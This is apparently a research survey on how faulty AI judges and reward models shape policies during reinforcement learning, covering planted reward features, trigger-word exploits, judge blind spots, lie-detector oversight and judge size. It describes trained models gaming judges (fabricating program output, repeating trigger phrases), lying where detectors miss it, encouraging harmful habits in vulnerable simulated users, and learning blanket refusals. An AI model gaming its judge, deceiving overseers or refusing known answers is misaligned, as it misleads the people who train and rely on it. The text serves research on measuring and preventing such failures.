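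The sweep also weakens the odds-ratio account. Wang and colleagues conclude that features with lower odds ratios took longer to discover at every α, but their figures don't support this when the two features are compared. At α = 0.3 the format feature had the higher ratio (0.88 against 0.79), yet its onset came 183 steps later. At α = 1.0 its ratio was again higher (0.95 against 0.87), and its onset came 192 steps later. The order matches the prediction only at α = 0.5, and only if the ratio covers the first 60 steps instead of the first 30. The mismatch may be due to the two features coming from different datasets, but the six runs that first suggested the relation also came from different datasets.

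### Why a bigger bonus doesn't spread faster

Wang and colleagues infer from the steady speed that the difficulty of producing a feature limits its spread. That could be true of the format feature, but it can't be the whole explanation. The policy could produce the lexical feature every time, and doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 didn't make it spread faster either.

GRPO itself may be responsible. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation removes much of the information about the size of a reward. Two answers that earn 0 and 1 get exactly the same advantages as two that earn 0 and 2.

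With more answers, a similar effect sets in gradually. Suppose four answers have clean scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the one with 0.4 has the planted feature. Its advantage is −0.45 without a bonus, +0.55 at α = 0.3, +1.03 at 0.5 and +1.50 at 1.0. It can't exceed +1.73, however large the bonus. If all four clean scores are equal, even a tiny bonus gives the full +1.73. So α matters most when it is small compared with the spread of clean scores. Once the bonus accounts for most of the difference between answers, raising it also raises the standard deviation almost proportionally, so the advantage changes little.

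Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights the researcher sets. A planted phrase is usually easier to produce than a good medical answer. A researcher who wants α to work as a graded dose should therefore include small values, or use the variant of GRPO without the division, in which the advantage keeps rising in proportion to α.

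### What three doses can show

Three dose levels can show the direction of an effect, and for the lexical feature, hacking began earlier with a larger bonus. They are much less informative about the shape of the curve. Hacking began 42 steps earlier at α = 0.5 than at 0.3, but only 21 steps earlier at 1.0 than at 0.5, which suggests that the effect levels off. But each dose had only one run, so there is no way to tell how much of this pattern is due to chance. The smallest bonus already produced hacking, so any minimum effective dose lies between 0 and 0.3, where there are no data.

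An experiment on video has the same limits. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained a model to answer questions about videos and penalized correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled, since such answers hardly depended on the order of events. Here the dose, λ, is the strength of that penalty, so a larger dose should reduce the flaw. The share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling settled at 0.91 with no penalty, 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 2.

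Xu calls this fall roughly linear. A straight line between the two outer values gives 0.70 for the middle one, and a curve that falls by a constant proportion gives 0.66. The measured value of 0.67 isn't enough to tell which is right. At λ = 4, the line would predict 0.05 and the curve 0.25. The fall would probably stop being linear before then, since random guessing on these five-choice questions gives about 0.20.

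A correct answer that survives shuffling earns 1 − λ, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Above λ = 0.9, the policy therefore earns more by answering wrongly than by answering correctly without watching. Both penalties tested were above that point, so the results don't show how a smaller penalty would affect the policy. The incentive to answer wrongly may partly explain why accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.61 and then 0.55.

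The result also depends on when the researcher measures it. At λ = 1, the share first climbed to 0.89 and then fell to 0.67, so a researcher who measured it at its peak would have seen almost no effect from this dose.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

CHERRL adds its bonus to a score on a continuous scale. Egashira and colleagues instead planted consistent errors in a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, which allowed them to use exact gold labels. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and tested them on 500 new sums.

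| What the judge does wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing (clean judge) | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of bad answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of good answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects good answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
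| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up near the clean result. Consistent rejections mostly caused delays, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In a plateau, accuracy improves at first, then stalls. When the judge accepted near misses, its wrongful acceptance rate was close to 100% by about step 50, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from. In a collapse, the policy loses the ability it had. The plateaus and the collapse recurred with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

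The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned a way of answering along with each word. It put "Certainly" in front of otherwise ordinary working, which was often correct, but for "python" it wrote a small program and then made up the output. Ordinary answers were right only about one time in five at the start, so a kind of answer that always earned the reward had a large advantage.

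### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute the advantage that each answer would have had under a perfect judge, then average this over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average gold-label advantage of the answers containing trigger t

In the earlier group of one good answer and three bad ones, the good answer has an advantage of +1.73 under a perfect judge, and each bad one has −0.58. If a faulty judge accepts any answer containing "to the result", and that phrase appears in the good answer and one bad one, the conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58. If another faulty judge accepts any answer containing "python", and that word appears in only one bad answer, the conditional advantage is −0.58.

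Both judges accept the good answer and one of the three bad ones. They have the same error rate and give this group the same rewards. But the first judge reinforces a phrase that tends to appear with correct working, while the second reinforces a habit that appears with mistakes.

Conditional advantage is closely related to the theory of Shapira and colleagues. Multiplying it by the trigger's frequency gives the covariance between the trigger and the gold-label advantage. In the example, "to the result" appears in half the answers, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. If the covariance is positive, training against even a perfect judge would tend to make the trigger more common.

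Egashira and colleagues tested the idea by training OLMo3-7B against 51 judges, each with a different three-token trigger that the untrained model already used in 5 to 15% of its answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Frequency at start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
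| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread and led to plateaus. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how often the policy used the trigger. The policy rarely used "let me verify" and learned to do without it. But "reason step by" was common enough to take over, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

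Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but these four cases don't support such a simple rule. Ordered from the lowest product to the highest, the final accuracies are 2, 89, 72 and 68%. Accuracy fell least when the product was slightly negative, because the policy never picked up the trigger.

CHERRL's results are similar in that its self-praise feature, which conflicted with answer quality, took longest to appear and did the most damage. Features that aligned with quality, or were nearly neutral, appeared sooner and mostly did less damage.

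### Why the error rate is not a dose

When a judge's errors are consistent, its total error rate can't be used to measure how much it has been weakened, because a judge with a lower rate can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the judge that accepted near misses both above and below the right number and made it reject those on one side. The new judge accepted fewer bad answers from the untrained policy, but training against it gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B.

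The likely reason is the direction of the judge's errors. If the right number is 1,000 and the judge accepts anything from 900 to 1,100, a policy unsure of the sum does best by aiming for the middle of that range, which is the right answer. If the judge accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, the middle is 1,050, and the policy learns to overestimate.

A very high error rate can also do little lasting harm. In another test, the judge rejected every answer in English, so its wrongful rejection rate began near 100%, but this only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task, while OLMo learned to repeat certain English words, which confused the program that identified the language.

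The judge's wrongful acceptance rate also depends on how often the policy writes the trigger. When the researchers used "python" as the trigger for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word, so the rate stayed at 0% and training went much as it did with a clean judge.

A better way to vary the bias is to change how reliably a single, fixed trigger works. Egashira and colleagues also ran judges that rewarded the trigger only some of the time. When the trigger "python" worked 100% of the time, it caused a collapse. At 80%, it held training back substantially, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all, and training was only slightly slower than with the clean judge.

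Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% reliability to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends only on gold labels, so making the trigger less reliable doesn't change it. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 0.9 once the policy has improved at arithmetic. At 100% reliability, an honest attempt can never earn more than using the trigger.

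This dose still isn't comparable across features. For "python", the damage appeared between 50% and 80% reliability. For "Certainly", the results improved more steadily as the trigger became less reliable. A researcher therefore needs a separate dose curve for each planted feature and has to measure the severity again at every level.

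## How large must a judge's blind spot be to change the policy?

A blind spot that affects a tiny share of the training set can still stop the policy from answering most questions on a subject. In Yue and Vance's experiment on capitals of former states, four wrongful rejections among 750 training questions made one model refuse most questions of that kind. The four rejections had this effect because they covered a large share of such questions in the training set, and the policy could recognise them in new examples.

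### Learning when to say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore has a higher expected score only when the judge is more likely than not to accept. Each of the 814 runs used 120 steps of GRPO on 750 questions, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Yue and Vance then tested each trained model on about 750 new questions.

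Most of the judges were open language models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, which estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At a threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and policies trained against it learned to answer every question. The researchers had to raise the threshold to teach the policies to abstain. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of answers.

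That strictness has a price. If a judge accepts a share A of all answers, and a share ρ of them is right, it must reject at least

1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. On one of the question sets, PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right before training, so a judge that accepts 35% must reject at least 58% of the right answers, however much it knows. The blind spot lies in which ones it rejects. One judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, and still rejected it because the threshold was 0.98.

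### Errors about one answer and errors about a kind

Some of a judge's errors affect only the questions on which they occur. To show this, Yue and Vance built a judge that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling function so they had no pattern. After the policy trained against this judge, the judge accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorised ones that the judge accepted. On new questions, the judge accepted 35–36% of the policy's wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

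The table compares several kinds of error. The last column divides the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

| What the judge does wrong | Carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by the scrambling function | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of every question type | 4% |
| Accepts the wrong answers that one particular language model accepts | 9% |
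| Accepts most wrong answers of five words or more | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers on eight question types | 77–87% |

An error carries over if it depends on something the policy can recognise in a new question or reproduce in its own answer. The policy can reproduce the long answers, like the planted phrases in CHERRL. Whether the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects seems to matter less. A direct test checked whether wrong rejections carry over more because they are more predictable, and found no clear difference.

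Correct verdicts about single answers don't carry over much to new questions either. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed. The judge's knowledge led to about one extra corrected answer in a hundred.

### The coverage series

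Yue and Vance measured the effect on a whole kind of question with a test about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals and Qwen 149. The severity of the flaw is the share of these 187 or 149 capitals that the policy refuses to give after training.

The judge reused the rejections that a strict Mistral judge had made on the training questions, with the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers set by hand. The table gives the average of two runs, with each run's result in brackets. The control columns show results for policies trained with random rejections.

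| Rejected of the twelve | Llama refuses | Llama control | Qwen refuses | Qwen control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% (9, 54) | 57% | 15% (12, 17) | 18% |
| 4 | 85% (79, 91) | 62% | 41% (34, 48) | 27% |
| 8 | 91% (89, 93) | 57% | 81% (78, 83) | 27% |
| 12 | 97% (95, 98) | 54% | 76% (67, 85) | 20% |

For Llama, most of the change happens between zero and four rejections, and nobody has tried one, two or three. Qwen's largest jump comes between four and eight. The small drop after eight is no larger than the difference between runs.

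Llama's 31% at zero coverage is higher than expected, since a policy with no planted flaw should lose little. The rest of the copied judge was still very strict, which made the policy refuse many things. Yue and Vance therefore repeated the two extreme settings with a more lenient judge, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the judge accepted all twelve answers (0, 1 and 13% in three runs) and 90% when the judge rejected all twelve (79, 93 and 100%). This comparison shows more clearly that the twelve verdicts cause the loss, although it tests only two doses.

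Other runs varied how often the judge rejected right answers to a whole type of question. When it rejected them 80% of the time, refusals on new questions of that type rose by 39 points, compared with only 10 points when it rejected them 50% of the time.

### Separating a blind spot from strictness

A strict judge makes a policy refuse more questions of every kind, starting with the less familiar ones. To measure this effect, the random controls used judges that followed the answer key but rejected right answers at random, at rates from 20 to 70%, with a new draw for every answer. Each policy was then compared with the three random-control runs that abstained about as often as it did on new questions.

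By this comparison, Llama loses 23 points more from four rejections than from strictness alone, and 43 points more from twelve. For Qwen the differences are 14 and 56 points.

Two further controls show that which questions a judge rejects matters more than how many. One judge rejected about as many training questions as the copied judge, but in whole question types that did not include capitals. The policies trained against it refused at most 2% of questions about former-state capitals. Another judge rejected the same number of questions scattered at random, including eight of Llama's twelve. Llama then refused 95% of questions about former-state capitals, but also 60% of those about present-day capitals. In a test that covered only former states, this general reluctance would have looked like a blind spot. In the coverage series, by contrast, the policies refused no more than 6% of questions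 about present-day capitals.

### Why the policy goes further than its judge

At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right, but only 46% of the present-day ones. Policies trained against it refused 89% and 5%, respectively, so the gap grew from 38 percentage points in the judge to 84 in the policies.

One reason for this is the reward. On a new question, the policy can't see the judge's verdict, so it can only go by the kind of question. If the judge rejects 84% of right answers to that kind, even a policy that is always right earns an average of 0.16 by answering and 0.5 by abstaining, so it does best to refuse every question of that kind. If the judge rejects 46%, answering earns 0.54, so the policy does best to answer every time. As a result, Llama also refused 62–95% of the former-state capital questions whose answers its own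 judge would have accepted.

The same arithmetic may explain why four rejections can be enough. The training set had 17 questions about former-state capitals, and Llama knew twelve of the answers. If it gets the other five wrong and the judge rejects k of the twelve, answering earns (12 − k)/17 on average. This average is 0.71 with no rejections, 0.47 with four and 0.24 with eight, and it first falls below 0.5 at the fourth rejection.

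This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen refused only 41% after four rejections. Yue and Vance also tested a rule based on expected reward, but it did not explain the differences between judges. In four settings where a real judge rejected five of the twelve, Llama later refused 7, 25, 38 and 65% of the category, so coverage alone does not determine severity. Those judges differed in how strict they were elsewhere.

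### Why accuracy and abstention rates miss the loss

A strict language-model judge mostly changes which questions the policy abstains on, and hardly changes how often it abstains. Policies trained against such judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections. With the lenient judge, rejecting all twelve answers slightly lowered Llama's overall abstention, from 8% to 6%.

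The average reward in that experiment fell from 74.1 to 71.4 points out of 100, although the researchers had expected a difference of at most 1.5. But little of this fall can come from the lost category. Llama knew the answers to only eleven questions about capitals of former states in the ordinary test set of 750. Saying "I don't know" to ten of these lowers the average by 10 × 0.5/750, or about 0.7 points. A developer without a control run would have no reason to notice a drop that small.

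A test that forces the model to answer would also miss the flaw, because training changed whether the policy used its knowledge but left the knowledge in place. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", policies trained against the strict judges gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the questions they had refused.

To find the loss, a developer has to know which kinds of question to check and count refusals separately for each. Yue and Vance suggest examining the judge before training, by taking the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. On fresh questions, this count predicted fairly well which kinds Llama would refuse under the strictest judges, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over ten kinds. At the lenient setting, the correlation was only 0.14.

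### Juries and other judges

Adding more judges doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. When one strict judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Policies trained against that vote refused 95% (Llama) and 85% (Qwen) of former-state questions.

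The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a developer could reasonably make it less strict. At a looser setting it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers didn't train a policy against that version.

With Sonnet as the judge, the policies refused none of the capitals they had known. A judge with no knowledge also did fairly well. The researchers sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy and, if at least 20 agreed, used the majority answer as the answer key. Policies trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the real key, and they refused 9–11% of the former-state capitals.

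A fixed answer key can have the same fault as a language model judge. On NQ-open, a set of search questions, the key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because it listed too few acceptable wordings. These errors occurred on all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. In four of six Qwen runs, the policy ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

The evidence so far comes from short factual questions and small models, with two to six runs per setting. The blind spots also carried over in three smaller models, but more weakly. Yue and Vance considered an experiment on open-ended requests, but the judges' errors there didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the experiment could not have tested the effect.

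### A blind spot in 2% of users

An earlier experiment gave the blind spot to some of the simulated users instead of tying it to certain questions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B on these users' ratings. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as smoking or gambling with a chatbot therapist. Users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit, while the others rewarded sensible advice.

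When the researchers reduced the share of vulnerable users from 100% to as little as 2%, the policy still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly. At 2%, its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training.

This dial changes the size of the vulnerable group in the population while the judge's error within that group stays nearly complete, unlike the dial that Yue and Vance used. The policy could recognise the group from its description, so even a small group offered a reliable reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is among the later studies that varied the coverage itself. It cites the experiment on user feedback as evidence that training on human preferences can produce deception.

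### Lies that the labeller is not warned about

Cundy and Gleave studied a judge with three parts. A cheap labeller compares a truthful answer with a deceptive one and tends to prefer the lie. A lie detector, which is a probe on the model's internal activations, flags some of the lies, and an expensive labeller then reviews those. The blind spot consists of the lies that the detector doesn't flag. If the detector's hit rate is h, the blind spot covers a share 1 − h of the lies.

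The data came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations. Each prompt contains the relevant facts, and a lie is an answer that contradicts them. An unflagged lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a flagged lie −1. These values set how often the simulated labellers chose each answer, so they preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time. A reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained against it.

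On average, a lie is therefore worth

2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h

which is more than the truth only if h is below one third. A policy that couldn't tell which lies would pass should become honest at any hit rate above that. With GRPO, however, a lie detector with a hit rate of 57% produced a policy that lied in 93% of its answers, compared with 22% for the untrained model. At a hit rate of 95%, the policy lied in 8%. The change from mostly lying to mostly honest was abrupt, and the paper places it at about 60, 70 or 75% in different passages.

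The average is a poor guide because GRPO lets the policy try many answers and find the kind of lie the judge misses. Cundy and Gleave compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of having the policy try its own. With DPO, lying rose only gradually as the hit rate fell, and a policy trained at a hit rate of 82% lied in 15% of its answers.

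The size of blind spot that does harm also depends on other training settings. The policy became honest at a hit rate of about 60% when the reward model learned from the labellers' choices, but only at about 75% when it learned from the exact rewards. At a hit rate of about 70%, a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. At about 90%, the penalty made much less difference, probably because the labels contained too few unflagged lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common.

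### The same dial on larger models

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), using hit rates from 60 to 99% and models with 0.6 to 405 billion parameters. They again found that high hit rates led to mostly honest policies. At a 99% hit rate, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers were undetected lies, compared with 14% for the largest.

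The 99% hit rate and the 34% rate of undetected lies use different thresholds, so they don't contradict each other. To compare all the runs, the researchers counted a lie as undetected if the lie detector gave it a probability below 0.999, a stricter threshold than the one used in training. The rate of undetected lies also falls if the policy becomes more honest or if its lies become easier to catch, so it doesn't separate these two effects.

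Before training, the smallest models already gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, so the fall with model size does not show that larger models resist the same blind spot better. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, in most of their experiments, how deceptive the model was at the start of reinforcement learning predicted the result about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did.

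Their curve of lying against hit rate was shallower than the 2025 curve. They attribute this mainly to controlling how far the policy could move in a different way and to training the reward model for less time. They also changed the instructions for the language model that supplied the gold labels. For one policy trained at a hit rate of about 70%, the model labelled 57.5% of answers deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person who checked the 33 disputed answers agreed with the new labels on 28, mostly because the model had missed lies of omission under the old instructions.

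A researcher can always reach a chosen hit rate by lowering the lie detector's threshold, but the detector may then flag many truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on other models' answers and applied it to those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. At the highest hit rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. In the standard procedure, these false alarms only add work for the expensive labeller. In a cheaper version, the judge rejects every flagged answer without review, including the truthful ones. Even so, the cheaper version produced about as few undetected lies as the standard one.

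The hit rate also depends on the kind of lie. Most of the Llama models' own deceptive answers came from explicit instructions to deceive, and the lie detector separated those from truthful answers almost perfectly. A small number came without such instructions, and the detector flagged only 9% of these for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of those lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. But if they count as lies, the detector misses more than 90% of spontaneous lies, even though its blind spot looks small on instructed ones.

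## Does a weaker judge model give steadily worse policies?

The easiest way to weaken a judge is to replace it with a smaller model. Within a model family, smaller judges have so far produced worse policies, but policy quality doesn't fall evenly with judge size. Judges of the same size from different families can also produce very different results.

Judge size is also hard to interpret as a measure of how much a judge has been weakened, because shrinking the judge adds an unknown mixture of noise, bias and blind spots. A judge with 1 billion parameters probably makes more random errors than one with 7 billion, is easier to sway with a confident tone, and has more subjects on which it is always wrong. In CHERRL, the researcher at least knows which feature earns the bonus α.

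### Reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on judge size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their judges were reward models, which are language models retrained to give each answer a single score. The largest, with 6 billion parameters, supplied the gold labels, which marked the better answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model.

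The gold score first rose and then fell as training went on. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. (This α has nothing to do with the bonus in CHERRL.) Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger judge therefore allows more training before the policy gets worse, and the policy gets better before that happens.

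This is the closest the literature comes to showing that a weaker judge gives steadily worse policies, but the trend fails when the judge is too small. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters did hardly better than chance and didn't fit the trend, so the researchers left them out.

The amount of data that a reward model learns from is another way to vary its quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

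√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. By this formula, cutting the data from 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 lowers the ceiling by only about 10%. The dial can't be that gentle all the way down, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

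### The fooled fraction

Reward models trained on gold labels are a favourable case, and many developers instead ask an ordinary language model whether an answer is right. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested such judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. The judge received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct.

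To compare judges that start with different error rates, Haosen Wang defined the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the judge's current wrongful acceptance rate and p₀ is the rate before training. The fraction is 0 if training has not changed the rate and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later accepted 86%. That is a gain of about 0.6 out of a possible 0.735, so the fooled fraction is 0.81. Because the judge's score is continuous, Haosen Wang set a cut-off for acceptance before training, at the level where the judge accepted 80% of right answers.

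The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 judges, with two to four runs per pairing. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.3, and the plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. Accuracy is the share of 200 new problems that the policy solves at step 150. Before training, it was 33% for the smaller policy and 61% for the larger one.

| Judge | Policy | Onset | Plateau | Accuracy |
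|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |

The plateau falls as the judge gets larger for both policies, but the sizes of the drops differ between them. For the smaller policy, the plateau falls by 0.16 from the 1.5B judge to the 3B judge and by 0.44 from the 3B judge to the 7B judge. For the larger policy, the drops are 0.31 and 0.24. Onset barely changes between the 1.5B and 3B judges, then roughly doubles or triples with the 7B judge.

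The fooled fraction measures the judge's errors, not the severity of the policy's flaw. The same data give a lower bound on that severity, because the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted is at least the acceptance rate minus the accuracy. For the smaller policy before training, this lower bound was 35% with the 1.5B judge, 24% with the 3B judge and 14% with the 7B judge. At step 150, it was 91%, 66% and 25%, respectively.

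Haosen Wang also trained both policies on gold labels as a control. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain. A policy that merely fails to improve under a weak judge may therefore be no worse than its control. However, the smaller policy's fall from 33% to 9% left it well below its control runs, which ended at 32%.

The wrong answers that fooled these judges contained no obvious trick. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the answer. Haosen Wang classified 220 such answers and found that 127 had a wrong plan and 54 had an arithmetic error. Zhou (2026) saw the same pattern when models trained on their own verdicts, in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed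 at 20%.

Zhou's wrong answers also fooled other judges. A panel of three judges from different families accepted 55% of them, even though all three had to agree. In Haosen Wang's runs, answers that fooled the 1.5B judge rarely fooled a 3B Llama judge, while those that fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. So training against a very weak judge may produce a flaw that other models easily spot, which would make a detector based on one of those models look better than it is.

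### Equal size, different results

Across model families, a judge's size poorly predicts the plateau. With the smaller policy, the plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 0.67 for a Llama judge with 8 billion and 0.85 for an OLMo judge with 7 billion. The OLMo judge did no better than the Qwen judge with 3 billion.

A better predictor is how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones before training. Haosen Wang measured this as the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Over all 12 pairings of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that discriminated better tended to let through fewer additional errors.

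There were clear exceptions. For the smaller policy, the Llama 3B judge had an AUC of 0.76, close to the Qwen 1.5B judge's 0.74. Yet the plateau for the Llama judge was 0.83, almost the same as for the Qwen 3B judge, whose AUC was 0.84. The AUC measures the judge on answers the policy writes before training, but training moves the policy towards answers that the judge may score much less accurately.

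A judge's prompt can matter as much as its size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using either a 3-billion-parameter or a 20-billion-parameter judge, and graded the results with a larger model. When the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, the policies averaged 34.1 points out of 100 with the small judge and 35.2 with the large one. When the verdict came first, the averages were 35.9 and 35.3. Moving the small judge's verdict ahead of its critique thus raised the average more than switching to the large judge did. The differences are small and vary between tests, but a researcher who changes the judge's size and prompt together couldn't tell which change had affected the policies.

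### The judge itself or the gap?

There are two accounts of why weak judges do harm. In the judge account, the judge's own ability determines how fast and how far a policy can fool it. In the gap account, this depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy. If the judge account is right, detector tests can use the same judge with every policy and expect roughly the same effect. If the gap account is right, testers have to reset the judge's strength for each new policy, and a judge that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for this year's.

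The gap account is intuitive, since a policy that knows more than its judge can make mistakes that the judge cannot recognise. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, likewise model oversight as a contest whose outcome depends on the abilities of both sides.

To separate the accounts, Haosen Wang used a crossed design, training both policies against each of several judges. This allows comparisons between pairings with similar size gaps but different judges. One comparison set the smaller policy with the 3B judge, which is 6.3 times its size, against the larger policy with the 7B judge, which is 4.9 times its size. Under the gap account, the 3B judge should take at least as long to be fooled, because it has the larger size advantage over its policy. Instead, the policy fooled it 2.6 times sooner and reached a plateau 0.40 higher. A similar comparison between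 the 1.5B and 3B judges gave the same result.

With the same judge, the larger policy narrows the gap, so if the gap account is right, it should fool the judge sooner. Both policies were trained against four judges. With three of them, the larger policy took longer to fool the judge and reached a lower plateau. With the 7B judge, it was slightly faster and reached a slightly higher plateau, but the difference in plateau disappears when correct answers that the marking program misread are excluded.

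Gao and colleagues had found something similar for reward models. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Haosen Wang also cites a creative writing experiment in which Raychev and colleagues varied both the policy and the reward model and found that the reward model's size mattered most.

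All this favours the judge account, but the 12 pairings cannot settle the matter. Haosen Wang measured the gap as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy before training)

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). Each policy has only one starting accuracy, so for a given policy the gap is just the transformed AUC minus a constant. Both measures then rank the judges in exactly the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can tell them apart, and two policies are very few. The plateau's correlation was −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For onset, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.15, and that difference is just as uncertain. The pairings also share judges and policies, so even these intervals are too narrow.

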